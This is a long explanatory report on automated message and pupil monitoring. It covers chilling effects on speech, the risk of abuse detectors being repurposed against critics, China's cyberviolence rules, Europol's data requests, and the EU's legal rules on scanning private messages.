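The most serious consequences have come from the police. In August 2023, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. She had made it in a chat tied to her school email, to friends who were teasing her about her tan by calling her Mexican. According to her parents' lawsuit against the school system, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she couldn't speak to her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

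A Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police at once, so the software was only part of the cause. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had misused a product meant to catch problems before they reach the police. He wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

In Lawrence, nine current and former pupils sued the district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their privacy and the freedom of the student press. The district had agreed to exempt student journalists, whose notes may identify confidential sources, but the plaintiffs say it never did. While the case was under way, the district switched from Gaggle to a similar service, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the pupils' legal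 fees over its slow response to requests for public records (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). A jury will consider the monitoring itself in January 2027.

### What pupils say they hold back

When Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, Oklahoma, learned that her school used Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. None of these searches broke any rule, but she told reporters, "I was too scared to be curious." Her father had asked the district to let her use her own laptop at school, and it had refused.

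Surveys suggest that many pupils speak less freely when they know their school monitors them. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021) reports an online survey of 420 high-school pupils. Among those whose school monitored them, six in ten agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew about the monitoring, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. Education Week (2022) reported that about half of pupils agreed with a similar statement a year later.

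The drop from six in ten to about half may not reflect much real change. The survey statement's wording changed from activity that "is being monitored" in 2021 to activity that "may be monitored" in 2022. With a sample of 420, chance alone could move the figure by about five points either way.

More seriously, both statements combine a behaviour with its cause, so a pupil who is guarded online for other reasons, such as embarrassment in front of classmates, may agree anyway. Nobody asked the same pupils how freely they wrote before the monitoring began. The answers show that many pupils believe monitoring inhibits them, which is weaker than evidence that they write less. The figures also don't distinguish pupils who keep quiet from those who move the conversation to a private phone.

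Pupils whose only computer belongs to the school can't easily write anywhere else. Education Week (2023) reported that special education teachers, and teachers in schools with federal funding for low-income pupils, were more likely to know of a pupil whom the police had contacted because of monitoring. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), more than six in ten pupils with a learning difference or physical disability said they weren't comfortable expressing their true thoughts when monitored, compared with about half of all pupils.

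The 2022 survey also found large differences between LGBTQ+ pupils and others:

| Pupils who said this had happened to them or to someone they knew, because of monitoring | LGBTQ+ pupils | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Someone revealed their sexuality or gender identity without consent | 29% | 9% |
| They got into trouble for something they did online | 56% | 44% |
| A counsellor or other adult contacted them about their mental health | 46% | 30% |
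| Police or another adult contacted them over a possible crime | 31% | 19% |

LGBTQ+ pupils probably know more LGBTQ+ pupils than other pupils do, and several friends may report the same incident, so the first row exaggerates the difference in personal risk. The last row is harder to explain this way. A pupil who has seen a friend outed has good reason to stop writing about sexuality on a school account, even if the software has never flagged them.

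That concern led the school board in Durham, North Carolina, to vote in 2023 to stop using the Gaggle software, although most staff had found it helpful in a pilot. One alert about self-harm had led to a pupil's unsupportive family learning that the pupil was LGBTQ+. Another alert had revealed something a pupil wrote for a teacher who had promised confidentiality.

### Has school monitoring saved lives?

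School officials believe that monitoring has helped pupils. Those in Lawrence say that Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a Vancouver counsellor called it good at catching self-harm. Alerts can also start conversations that would not have happened otherwise. In one district near Seattle, monitoring made it easier for a middle-school pupil to speak. The pupil, who may have been a victim of trafficking, used the monitored account to ask for help, knowing that a staff member would read the messages.

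Individual cases like this are believable, but they don't show how many deaths the software prevents. Some of the pupils might have found help another way, and the cases leave out pupils the software missed or an intervention harmed. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations. Some of those may have prevented a suicide and some may have done harm, but the count doesn't show how many. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, says a very high number of children remember such examinations as traumatic.

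A 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, which Bryan and Lurye cite, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and nobody has independently shown that monitoring reduces suicide or violence. A single district has too few suicides to show an effect. At an assumed rate of 10 a year per 100,000 pupils, a district the size of Vancouver would expect about two, so one or three in a given year could be chance. Gaggle's 6 million pupils would be a large enough group, with about 600 suicides a year at the same rate. Researchers might be able to detect a 10% reduction by comparing districts that adopted the software at different times.

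The comparison should also include other uses of the money. Vancouver agreed to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three years, about the cost of one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, argued that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors to act on them.

The case that monitoring stops bullying is weaker still. The Owasso school district received close to 1,000 alerts in the 2023–24 school year, 168 of them for harassment. That year Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager at Owasso High School, died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. The district already had those reports, so better detection would not have fixed its failure to respond.

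Schools also often use monitoring for discipline. In the 2022 survey, 70% of teachers at schools with monitoring said that schools used it to find breaches of disciplinary rules, while 47% said that schools used it to find mental health crises. Of the same teachers, 78% knew of pupils who had been flagged for discipline because of it, and 54% knew of pupils who had been sent to a counsellor because of it. These are shares of teachers, so they don't show what happens after a typical alert. But pupils in such schools have reason to fear punishment, and a pupil who fears punishment is less likely to write something that would have led to help.

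### Evidence from outside schools

Researchers have found some evidence of changed behaviour that doesn't rely on self-reports. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. Penney used the leaks as a natural experiment. He chose 48 Wikipedia articles on topics that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs, and surveyed 415 people to check that they considered the topics sensitive. He then analysed the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totalled 81 million.

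Comparing average views before and after June 2013 would be misleading, because traffic may have been falling anyway. Penney instead used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. In its simplest form the model is

views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the event

where "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The term c measures the sudden change and d the change in the trend. According to The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's own newspaper, the sudden drop was over 30%. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by the research group where Penney was a fellow, puts it at nearly 30% and reports a larger fall for the topics that people had rated most sensitive.

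The larger fall for more sensitive topics is the most persuasive evidence, because a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic wouldn't produce it. Penney also ran the analysis on all Wikipedia articles for comparison. But The Signpost points out that the data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This gradual move can't easily explain a sudden drop, but it could explain some of the continuing decline that Penney interpreted as a long-term chilling effect. Wars also increase traffic to articles about terrorism, and with only 32 monthly figures, a few unusual months can shift the trend line.

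Penney modelled his study on an earlier one by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, which used the same event and found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by 5%. Both studies found a drop, but Penney's estimate is six times as large, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Both also measured what people looked up rather than what they were willing to say.

Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) tested the "spiral of silence", a theory that people constantly gauge what the majority thinks and keep quiet when they disagree, for fear of exclusion. Quartz reported that Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes on the Islamic State group in Iraq and measured how likely they were to comment on it, like it, share it or post something similar.

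Surveillance strengthened the spiral of silence. People who considered government surveillance justified were more willing to speak when they thought most others agreed with them, and less willing when they thought they were in the minority. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* adds that people who merely tolerated surveillance showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Together these two groups made up most of the participants. Surveillance therefore mainly discouraged opinions that people thought were unpopular, and a count of posts might miss this if people with popular views posted more.

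The experiment's participants form small groups once they are split by attitude, and they risked nothing by saying they would comment on an invented post. But the experiment has an advantage over Penney's study because it compares people under the same conditions at the same time.

None of these studies concerns a platform that scans private messages for grooming. The effect on such a platform could be smaller, since the software looks for a narrow type of crime and most users are never contacted because of it. It could also be larger, since people discuss sex, illness and family quarrels in private messages, and wrongful bans for child exploitation have made the risk easy to imagine. A platform could measure the effect without reading any more than it already does, by showing a notice about scanning to a random half of its users. It could then compare how many messages each half sends and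 how many users in each half move to another service.

### Silence caused by bullies

Such a test should look separately at users who have been targets of abuse, because bullying also silences people. In the invented thread about Mia's drawing, Mia will most likely stop posting drawings, but she might have continued if a detector had hidden the mocking comments. The spiral of silence theory supports this argument as well as the case against surveillance, because it holds that people stay silent mainly for fear of being excluded by others.

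Bullying and monitoring may silence the same pupils. A gay teenager may stay quiet for fear that classmates will mock them or that the software will alert an adult. Surveys of monitored pupils can't show which matters more, since they cover only monitoring. Hiding abusive comments from public threads seems likely to help targets speak without inhibiting them much. Reading private documents and searches helps them less, because bullies don't usually contact their victims there.

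### What the Eurobarometer asked

In summer 2023, Ipsos interviewed 26,270 adults online across the EU for the European Commission's Eurobarometer report *Protection of children against online sexual abuse* (2023). The proposed law to require detection was supported by 78% and opposed by 13%. Using AI to detect grooming or imminent abuse was supported by 84%, and scanning messages on a platform with a significant risk of abuse by 87%. Support was 83% even for detection in end-to-end encrypted messages.

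The wording of some questions favoured those answers. Before asking about the law, Ipsos told people that detecting abuse in online exchanges, "voluntary or not", would become illegal unless the law passed by August 2024. This made opposition to the proposal sound like support for a ban on detection. EU lawmakers could also extend the temporary rules, and they did so in 2024. Ipsos told people that detection tools might interfere with privacy, but its questions about those tools didn't mention false alarms or the scanning of people under no suspicion.

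The European Commission also reported that 96% considered detecting child abuse at least as important as online privacy. This combines the 60% who chose "more important" with the 36% who chose "equally important". Another 2% put privacy first, so 38% considered privacy at least as important as detection.

Neutral wording would probably reduce the support, but it is unlikely to reverse a majority of 78% to 13%. Support was also weaker among the young:

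| | Aged 18–24 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support the proposed law | 41% | 62% |
| Support scanning messages on high-risk platforms | 78% | 92% |
| Consider detecting abuse more important than online privacy | 45% | 66% |
| Know a child who has been a victim of online sexual abuse | 20% | 3% |

The youngest adults were the most likely to know a victim and the least enthusiastic about scanning, though most still supported it. Ipsos didn't interview anyone under 18.

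The European Commission published no figures on whether people would write differently if software scanned their messages, and people's support for scanning doesn't show whether they would. In the 2021 American survey, half of pupils said they were comfortable with monitoring, but six in ten monitored pupils said they kept their true thoughts to themselves. In Stoycheff's experiment, the people who thought surveillance was justified became quieter about their minority opinions, while the others did not.

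## Can a detector of harm be turned on other targets?

Critics of scanning warn that software for finding child abuse will end up finding dissidents. They are making a technical claim, that someone could point the same software at a different target, and an institutional one, that a government, police force or company would want to and nobody would stop it. Researchers call it function creep when a system is used for purposes beyond the one that justified it.

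### Retargeting four kinds of tool

Imagine a mayor who wants to know which residents are sharing a cartoon that mocks him, and which are accusing him of taking bribes. The platform they use already scans for child sexual abuse. The work needed to help the mayor depends on the tool:

| Tool | What someone must change | What it would then find |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Add the cartoon's fingerprint to the list | Copies of that cartoon |
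| Conventional classifier | Label many messages about the mayor and retrain the program | Messages like the labelled ones |
| Sentinel | Replace the examples in the harmful index | Users whose recent messages resemble the new examples |
| Language model with a written policy | Rewrite the policy | Whatever the policy describes, as far as the model understands it |

Adding a fingerprint to the list takes seconds, and the change is hard to spot because a fingerprint is a string of digits. Someone reading the list can't tell whether it came from a cartoon or an abuse image. A reviewer who opened the matched file would notice at once, but US law doesn't require companies to look at a file before reporting it. Hash matching can't find a new accusation, because its fingerprint isn't on the list.

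A conventional classifier takes the most work to redirect. One trained on grooming gives meaningless scores to complaints about a mayor, so somebody would have to collect and label examples. Language models now reduce this work because they can draft the labels.

Sentinel needs fewer examples, and InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* describes it as suitable for "a wide range of use cases". Suppose the message "He took money for the bridge contract" has a similarity of 0.5 to ordinary chat and 0.2 to the grooming examples. It scores no more than 0. If someone replaces the grooming examples with accusations against the mayor, the message's similarity to the harmful examples might rise to 0.7. The ratio of the two similarities is then 1.4 and its logarithm about 0.34, well above the 0.1 that marks a message as leaning harmful.

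ROOST, which distributes Sentinel, also says that version 2 lets teams test the program on their own labelled data. A platform with a legitimate new use needs this feature, but it would help the mayor just as much.

A language model takes the least work to retarget, since one new sentence in its policy might be enough. ROOST invites its community members to share such policies so that a small platform can borrow one that works. The results may be inaccurate. For example, more than four in five of Llama 4 Scout's flags on Instagram messages were wrong. But a mayor who wants to frighten his critics can tolerate many more false alarms than a team that reports suspects to the police. A retargeted detector can therefore be useful to its new owner even when it is too inaccurate to be useful for protecting children.

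### The metal detector

In *Myth Busting & Facts on the Proposed Regulation on Child Sexual Abuse* (2025), ECLAG, the coalition of child protection groups, argues that detection technology is "extremely difficult and costly" to repurpose. It compares detection to a metal detector, which finds metal and ignores everything else underground.

The comparison to a metal detector fits a finished classifier, which can recognise only what its developers trained it on. It fits hash matching as long as the list stays the same, but whoever controls the list can change what the system detects. It doesn't fit Sentinel or a language model that follows a written policy, because their developers designed them to take new targets.

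ECLAG's case for scanning encrypted services also weakens the comparison. ECLAG points out that companies already check users' devices for viruses and malicious links, and argues that they could detect child abuse "in the exact same manner, using the same technology". A technique that can be extended from viruses to child abuse can also be extended to other targets.

Ana-Maria Cretu and Shubham Jain of Imperial College London found that someone could secretly alter a system for scanning images on users' devices so that it also recognised faces, according to European Press Prize's *The EU Fight Against Child Pornography Stokes Fears of Widespread Online Surveillance*. This was a laboratory demonstration with images rather than text. But it means that inspecting the list of banned files may not reveal everything the system detects, since the program that compares images with the list can have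 a second purpose.

ECLAG also argues that governments already have spyware such as Pegasus, so abuse detection gives them nothing new. But a government has to choose whose phone to infect with spyware, whereas scanning covers everyone on a service and can reveal critics the government had never heard of.

ECLAG's argument is stronger on who would control the technology than on the technology itself. Under the proposed EU law, the new EU Centre would maintain the databases that companies use for detection, and neither companies nor national police could add to them. Scanning orders would also be time-limited. The second claim concerns whether institutions would respect such limits.

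### What Europol asked for

In July 2022, two months after the European Commission proposed the law, the head of its home affairs department met Catherine De Bolle, the director of Europol, the EU's police agency. Journalists later obtained the minutes through a freedom of information request.

According to the minutes, Europol told the Commission that "there are other crime areas that would benefit from detection". The Commission "signalled understanding" but "flagged the need to be realistic" about what Europol could expect, given how sensitive the proposal was. Europol's remit already covered more than 30 kinds of serious crime, as *Europol’s Data Dominance* notes, so "other crime areas" could include many kinds of crime.

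Europol also asked for the data itself. According to the minutes quoted in Techdirt's *Europol Tells EU Commission*, the EU Centre should not filter the data, because "even an innocent image might contain information" that could later be useful to police. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* reports that a Europol official said the agency needed "quality data" to train algorithms.

The second request may matter more than the first, because filtering by the Centre is the main protection for people whom software wrongly flags. Europol wanted to remove that protection before the Centre even existed. Without it, police could have kept an innocent family photograph as training material.

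Techdirt reports that Europol didn't get what it requested. The request is therefore evidence that a police agency wanted to widen the system, but not that anyone diverted such a system to other targets. Ross Anderson, then professor of security engineering at Cambridge, said the security and intelligence community had told EU policymakers that once the machinery existed, targeting terrorism too would be "entirely a policy decision". He predicted that no lawmaker would oppose the extension after an attack.

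*Schlagwort*, a page of article summaries on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that members of parliament called for extending message scanning to pornography, migration and drugs. It adds that, in an earlier debate, supporters of website blocking also began by targeting child abuse and then sought to block other things.

### China's cyberviolence rules

China is the clearest case of a government requiring platforms to build detectors for a broad category, officially called "cyberviolence", which covers bullying and mass online attacks. *关于依法惩治网络暴力违法犯罪的指导意见* (2023), guidance on criminal cases from the country's highest court, chief prosecutors and police ministry, describes insults, rumours and invasions of privacy aimed at individuals.

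Rules for platforms then took effect on 1 August 2024. Cao (2024), in *Regulation to target online insults, rumors*, reports that platforms must use technologies such as AI and big data to identify cyberviolence, and keep a library of typical cases. Their warning systems must consider who is involved, what the posts contain, how many people take part and how often they post. These criteria fit the definition of bullying better than most research classifiers do, because they cover signs of a campaign as well as rude words.

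A campaign of criticism has the same features. Suppose 3,000 people accuse a hospital director of taking bribes over two days. Their campaign has one target, many participants and a rising number of hostile posts. According to China Justice Observer's *China Issues New Regulations to Combat Cyber Violence* (2024), the definition of cyber violence includes "accusation" and "ridicule" that affect someone's health, and platforms must tell the authorities about a marked rise in views, searches or comments. The detector can therefore catch the director's critics without being retargeted. Only the truth of the accusation distinguishes them from bullies, and the warning system cannot check whether it is true.

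In July 2026 China's internet regulator published a draft law that goes further. CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main changes:

- The definition covers sustained conduct against "individuals or organisations", so the hospital could count as a victim as well as its director.
- Platforms must build databases of the features of cyberviolence, along with early-warning models.
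- The heaviest fines reach 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million yuan for a responsible employee.

Platforms would also have to verify users' real identities before letting them post or send instant messages, according to Wang and Woo's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). They would keep blacklists of repeat offenders, and the question-and-answer site Zhihu has already begun to curb anonymous accounts, according to The Next Web's *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse* (2026). The hospital's critics would then risk being identified as well as having their posts removed. Human Rights Watch warns in *China cybercrime bill entrenches censorship surveillance* (2026) that a separate cybercrime bill would make it easier for the authorities to trace people across platforms.

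The government's draft law addresses a real problem, since some victims of online attacks in China have killed themselves. Experts quoted in *Draft law unveiled to combat cyberbullying* (Cao, 2026) praise the draft as "people-centered". The Next Web describes a "one-click protection" that would let a target block incoming messages and comments without anyone having to judge who is a critic.

Chinese officials and scholars have also discussed the risk to criticism. 新民周刊's *网暴之恶* (2023), an article in a Chinese news weekly, describes a clause in the draft of the 2023 guidance under which criticism of someone's words or actions, even if biased or extreme, would not be a criminal insult unless it amounted to wanton abuse or malicious vilification. 王 (2024), in *论网络暴力的平台技术治理*, an article in a Chinese law journal, argues that detection models should weigh the context and the relationship between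 the people involved, and that users should have rights to notice and to an explanation of the algorithm.

A clause like the one on criticism helps a critic more in court than on a platform, where staff and software have to decide quickly and the company risks a fine for leaving abuse up but little for removing a fair complaint.

There is little evidence about how platforms have applied the 2024 rules. The OECD's *Platforms Leverage AI to Combat AI-Fueled Online Harassment* (2025) mentions AI filters such as the "Shield" on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, but not what they removed. Cao reported in 2024 that convictions for online defamation roughly doubled in 2023, but the increase came before the rules took effect, and the figure doesn't separate bullies from critics.

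China censors political criticism by other means. HRIC (2026), an advocacy group for human rights in China, describes how posts about a fatal dam breach were deleted and how an automated system on the messaging app WeChat flagged readers' harmless comments. Neither example involves a known cyberviolence detector. The government can already silence people without the new rules, so their main effect may be to give a more respectable reason for removing posts and to link more posts to their authors' names.

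### Bullying laws without detectors

Governments can also use laws against online harassment to punish critics without detection software. In 2019 a Ugandan court convicted the academic Stella Nyanzi of cyber harassment over a Facebook poem that insulted President Yoweri Museveni. The High Court overturned the conviction in 2020, after she had spent more than a year in prison. Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act of 2015 defined cyberstalking so broadly that it covered false messages sent to cause "annoyance", and police used it against journalists. The court of the West African bloc ECOWAS ruled in 2022 that the provision violated freedom of expression, and Nigeria narrowed it in 2024.

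Finding a public poem by a well-known opponent didn't require a classifier. Like the Chinese rules, these cases involve a vague category, and they show what officials can do with one. A detector would let officials apply such a category to people who aren't well known.

| Case | Automated detection? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Europol's requests, 2022 | Proposed, not in use | Europol asked for wider use and unfiltered data, and didn't get them |
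| China's cyberviolence rules | Yes, by law | A broad category could cover criticism, but little is known about what platforms remove |
| Uganda and Nigeria | No | Authorities used vague offences against critics |
| American school monitoring | Yes | Schools used software bought for safety to enforce discipline |

School monitoring is the best-documented case of function creep with working detectors. In the survey of teachers, more respondents knew of schools using monitoring to catch rule-breaking than to find mental health crises. Staff were already receiving the alerts and found another use for them, without anyone having to change a law or deceive a vendor.

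### Do the safeguards hold?

A legal limit on Europol's use of data worked for a while and then gave way. In 2020 and 2021, police broke into encrypted phone networks that criminals used. Europol's job was to pass the messages to national police, but Computer Weekly found that it also copied them and planned seven machine-learning models to search the more than 60 million message exchanges from one network, EncroChat.

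The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, insisted on reviewing the plan, and Europol paused it. Europol never used the models, because it had no legal mandate to develop AI for criminal investigations. In January 2022 the EDPS also ordered the agency to delete personal data that it had kept unlawfully for years, according to EDRi's *Secret negotiations about Europol*.

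Weeks after the EDPS enforced the limit, EU lawmakers agreed on a new mandate for Europol. The mandate gave the agency a legal basis for practices that the EDPS had been investigating, European Business Review reported. A document from the Council of the European Union now argues for a review of Europol's mandate that goes "beyond targeted amendments".

The messages from the encrypted networks came from suspected criminals, but national authorities had also been sending Europol data about people with no established link to crime. An elected parliament is entitled to change the law, so a promise that scanning will stay limited to child abuse holds only until a later majority decides otherwise.

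**Independent control of the lists.** The EU Centre would make it harder for one government to slip a cartoon of a mayor into the lists. Its independence would depend partly on whom it relied on for expertise. Thorn, which sells detection software that companies could use under the law, offered to help the Commission create the Centre's database. Thorn knows the subject well and the offer may have been generous, but the Centre would be judging Thorn's products. Requiring two bodies in different countries to approve each entry would add further protection.

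Outside audits by the EDPS have had some success. Since October 2023 Europol has used a program called EU Cares to download NCMEC's reports, check them against its own records and send them to national police. The EDPS found that Europol had "failed to fully assess the risks" of automating this work, and Europol agreed to mark doubtful data as unconfirmed and improve how it removes withdrawn reports.

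Europol's internal inspectors have less power. Its fundamental rights officer can only advise, and admits in many assessments that no tools exist for judging the effect of AI on fundamental rights. The parliamentary group that monitors Europol can ask questions but can't enforce anything. Outsiders struggle to see the documents. The European Ombudsman (2025) investigated a complaint after Europol withheld some of its correspondence with Thorn and with the Commission about the scanning proposal. Europol told Computer Weekly that its use of personal data is under tight supervision, and that publishing its risk assessments could help criminals.

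**Public error reports** could reveal a diversion, but only by accident. In 2024, Google's reviewers failed to confirm 10 of 1,834 hash matches. If someone had added the mayor's cartoon and it had produced 500 more matches, the reviewers would have rejected them and the error ratio would have risen from 0.54% to about 22%. The report would not reveal the diversion if the company didn't review matches or had agreed to help the mayor.

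### The record of hash matching

The best argument against fears of function creep is that hash matching has been used for well over a decade with few proven diversions to other targets. ECLAG counts more than 200 companies that use detection technology and claims "no issue of misuse or privacy concerns". Its denial of privacy concerns is too strong, given the father in San Francisco who lost his Google account over medical photographs. But Google's software was looking for child abuse when it flagged him, so his case was an error, not a diversion.

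Hash matching has spread openly to other targets. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, and Ofcom has publicly recommended hash matching for intimate images. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA on condition that companies use it only against child sexual abuse. So far, companies have mostly extended hash matching by announcing new lists, and have not been caught secretly adding other material to an existing one.

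This is probably because an abuse image is illegal almost everywhere whatever its context, reviewers can recognise an image that doesn't belong on a list, and companies would face a scandal if they were caught misusing one. Detecting bullying in text has neither of the first two advantages. Reviewers disagree about what counts as bullying, so they may not notice when a critic's post has been wrongly flagged. The record is therefore reassuring about lists of abuse images in countries with independent courts and a free press, but it provides little evidence about text classifiers for broad categories.

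The record also depends on what outsiders can see, and the lists are secret for good reason. An auditor could test the record by drawing a random sample of flagged items and checking what each one was. If one flag in 200 was unrelated to child abuse, a sample of 600 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. This check would catch a platform that had begun flagging political posts in bulk, but it would probably miss one cartoon among a million flags.

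An auditor with legal access to the original files could check a hash list by recomputing every file's fingerprint and removing any entry that matched none of them. A text classifier has no such list, so the auditor could instead run invented complaints about mayors, employers and ministers through it, along with ordinary chat, and look for scores that were too high.

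## What does the law allow?

The rules depend mostly on where the users are. In the European Union, a company needs a special exemption to scan private messages for grooming. American law allows companies to scan but doesn't require it, and British law lets a regulator order scanning.

### The EU's rule on private messages

Under the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, nobody except the people in a conversation may listen to it, store it or monitor it without their consent. The directive also restricts the use of traffic data, such as who wrote to whom and when. For years these rules bound telephone companies but not webmail or messaging apps, which fell outside the legal definition of a communications service. A new definition that included them took effect on 21 December 2020. Companies that had been scanning messages under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, could then no longer rely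 on that law alone.

According to *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, reports to NCMEC about accounts in the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks. Abuse is unlikely to have fallen with the reports, so much of the reporting evidently depended on companies feeling legally safe.

National governments can make their own exceptions to the directive to fight crime, but not all have. The EU therefore adopted the Interim Regulation in July 2021. It suspends the confidentiality rules for companies that look for child sexual abuse and meet a list of conditions.

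The exemption covers no other purpose. A messaging app that wanted to scan private chats in the EU for bullying would need its users' consent or a national law. Platforms don't need the exemption to scan public posts, because those aren't confidential. Chat inside a game is a borderline case, because EU telecoms law excludes messaging that is only a minor feature of another service and mentions online games as a possible example. That may be why Roblox isn't among the five companies that report to the European Commission.

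A company that uses the exemption still needs a legal ground under the GDPR for scanning. The five companies gave the European Commission three grounds: protecting someone's vital interests, carrying out a task in the public interest, and pursuing their own legitimate interests. Yubo, the only one that reported looking for grooming, relied on all three. EDRi's *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) argues it is unclear which ground could justify scanning everyone, and notes that the German government has advised German providers not to scan.

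### How the exemption lapsed and came back

The Interim Regulation was meant to last until a permanent law replaced it. In 2024 the EU extended it to 3 April 2026. In December 2025, with the permanent law still unfinished, the Commission proposed another two-year extension.

On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament backed extending the exemption from the ePrivacy Directive on narrower terms, by 458 votes to 103 with 63 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission's proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*. The Council, which represents the national governments, wanted the Commission's text unchanged, and the two sides failed to agree. On 26 March Parliament rejected the extension, with 228 votes in favour, 311 against and 92 abstentions, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exemption lapsed after 3 April.

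EDRi, which opposes general scanning, disputes the claim that Parliament voted against protecting children. It says the March vote had been scheduled to approve a deal that was never reached, and that the conservative EPP group then used the vote to try to align Parliament's position with the Council's, which a majority refused. Most members had backed a limited extension 15 days earlier, which supports EDRi's account. But members also knew that refusing would leave companies without legal cover in just over a week.

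On the day of the vote, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about the expiry, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. NCMEC's figures for April to July 2026 should show whether reports fell as they had five years earlier.

In July the Council sent its text back to Parliament for a second reading. There, Parliament can reject or amend a text only with a majority of all its members, so absences and abstentions help the Council. According to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), members received 31 amendments on 9 July and adopted five. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026) explains that these exclude messages protected by end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read.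 The Council accepted the changes later that month, and the renewed exemption runs until 3 April 2028.

### What companies may do about grooming

The official July text of the *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) lets companies scan for "solicitation of children". This term is narrower than "grooming" as researchers use it, because it refers to an offence in EU criminal law. An adult commits the offence by proposing to meet a child below the age of sexual consent in order to abuse them and then taking steps towards the meeting, or by trying to get sexual images from such a child. Weeks of compliments and small talk are not an offence in themselves. The software may look for signs of "possible" solicitation, so early messages can count towards a flag, but a reviewer has to decide whether they amount to a suspected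 crime.

The main conditions for detecting solicitation are:

- The software may detect patterns that point to possible abuse, but it must not be "able to deduce the substance of the content of the communications".
- It must rely on relevant indicators and objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child.
- The company must assess the privacy risks, consult a data protection authority in advance and report how it has followed the authority's advice. Companies that were already scanning have eight months to complete this, if they begin within the first month.
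- A person must confirm a suspicion before the company reports it.
- The company must tell users clearly that it scans. If it blocks an account, it must also tell the user how to complain to the company or a supervisory authority, or go to court.

Companies may not scan audio, or any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be applied" seem to rule out checking a message on the sender's phone before the app encrypts it.

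The condition about "substance" is hard to reconcile with the most promising detectors. Sentinel compares messages with stored examples, which could pass as pattern detection. A large language model that reads a whole conversation and summarises it for a reviewer is much harder to describe that way. A company could therefore have to choose between a more accurate detector and one that more clearly complies with the law.

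The regulation sets no minimum accuracy. Companies must keep errors as low as possible and publish figures on their false positives, but they don't have to estimate how many groomers they miss. The Commission found in 2025 that none of the five companies had told it whether they met the requirements to carry out privacy assessments, consult a data protection authority and choose the least intrusive technology.

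### The permanent law

The Commission proposed the permanent law, the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, in May 2022. It would have let a court or independent authority issue a "detection order", requiring a service to scan for known abuse images, new ones or grooming. An order could last up to 24 months for images and 12 months for grooming. Critics call the plan "chat control". Since then, Parliament and the Council have both moved away from the proposal, in different directions:

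| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament | Council, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can authorities order a service to scan? | Yes, including messages of people under no suspicion | Yes, but only specific users, with a judge's approval | No, but the Commission must reconsider this within three years |
| Can companies choose to scan everyone? | No, orders would replace voluntary scanning | No | Yes, permanently |
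| Does it cover grooming? | Yes | No, only known abuse images | Governments disagree |

The governments are defending voluntary scanning of everyone, while Parliament wants compulsory scanning of a few suspects. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) described this as the central dispute in June 2026.

Under the Council's version, companies would still have to assess how offenders could misuse their services and reduce the risk, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches, according to Freshfields. A company that authorities classed as high-risk might decide that scanning was the easiest way to prove it had done enough.

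Talks on the permanent law began in December 2025. The sixth round of top-level negotiations ended in September 2026 without agreement on private chats, as Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. A leaked German diplomatic cable from 18 November describes the governments' positions. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, at least nine countries want companies to be able to scan for known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. Several other countries would accept scanning for known and new images, and some want it only for known ones.

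In the cable, Spain's representative supported scanning by pointing out that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If outsiders could find the videos, they were probably public, and companies don't need an exemption from the confidentiality rules to remove public videos. The Commission's representative made a more relevant argument, that legal uncertainty was keeping some companies from searching at scale across the EU.

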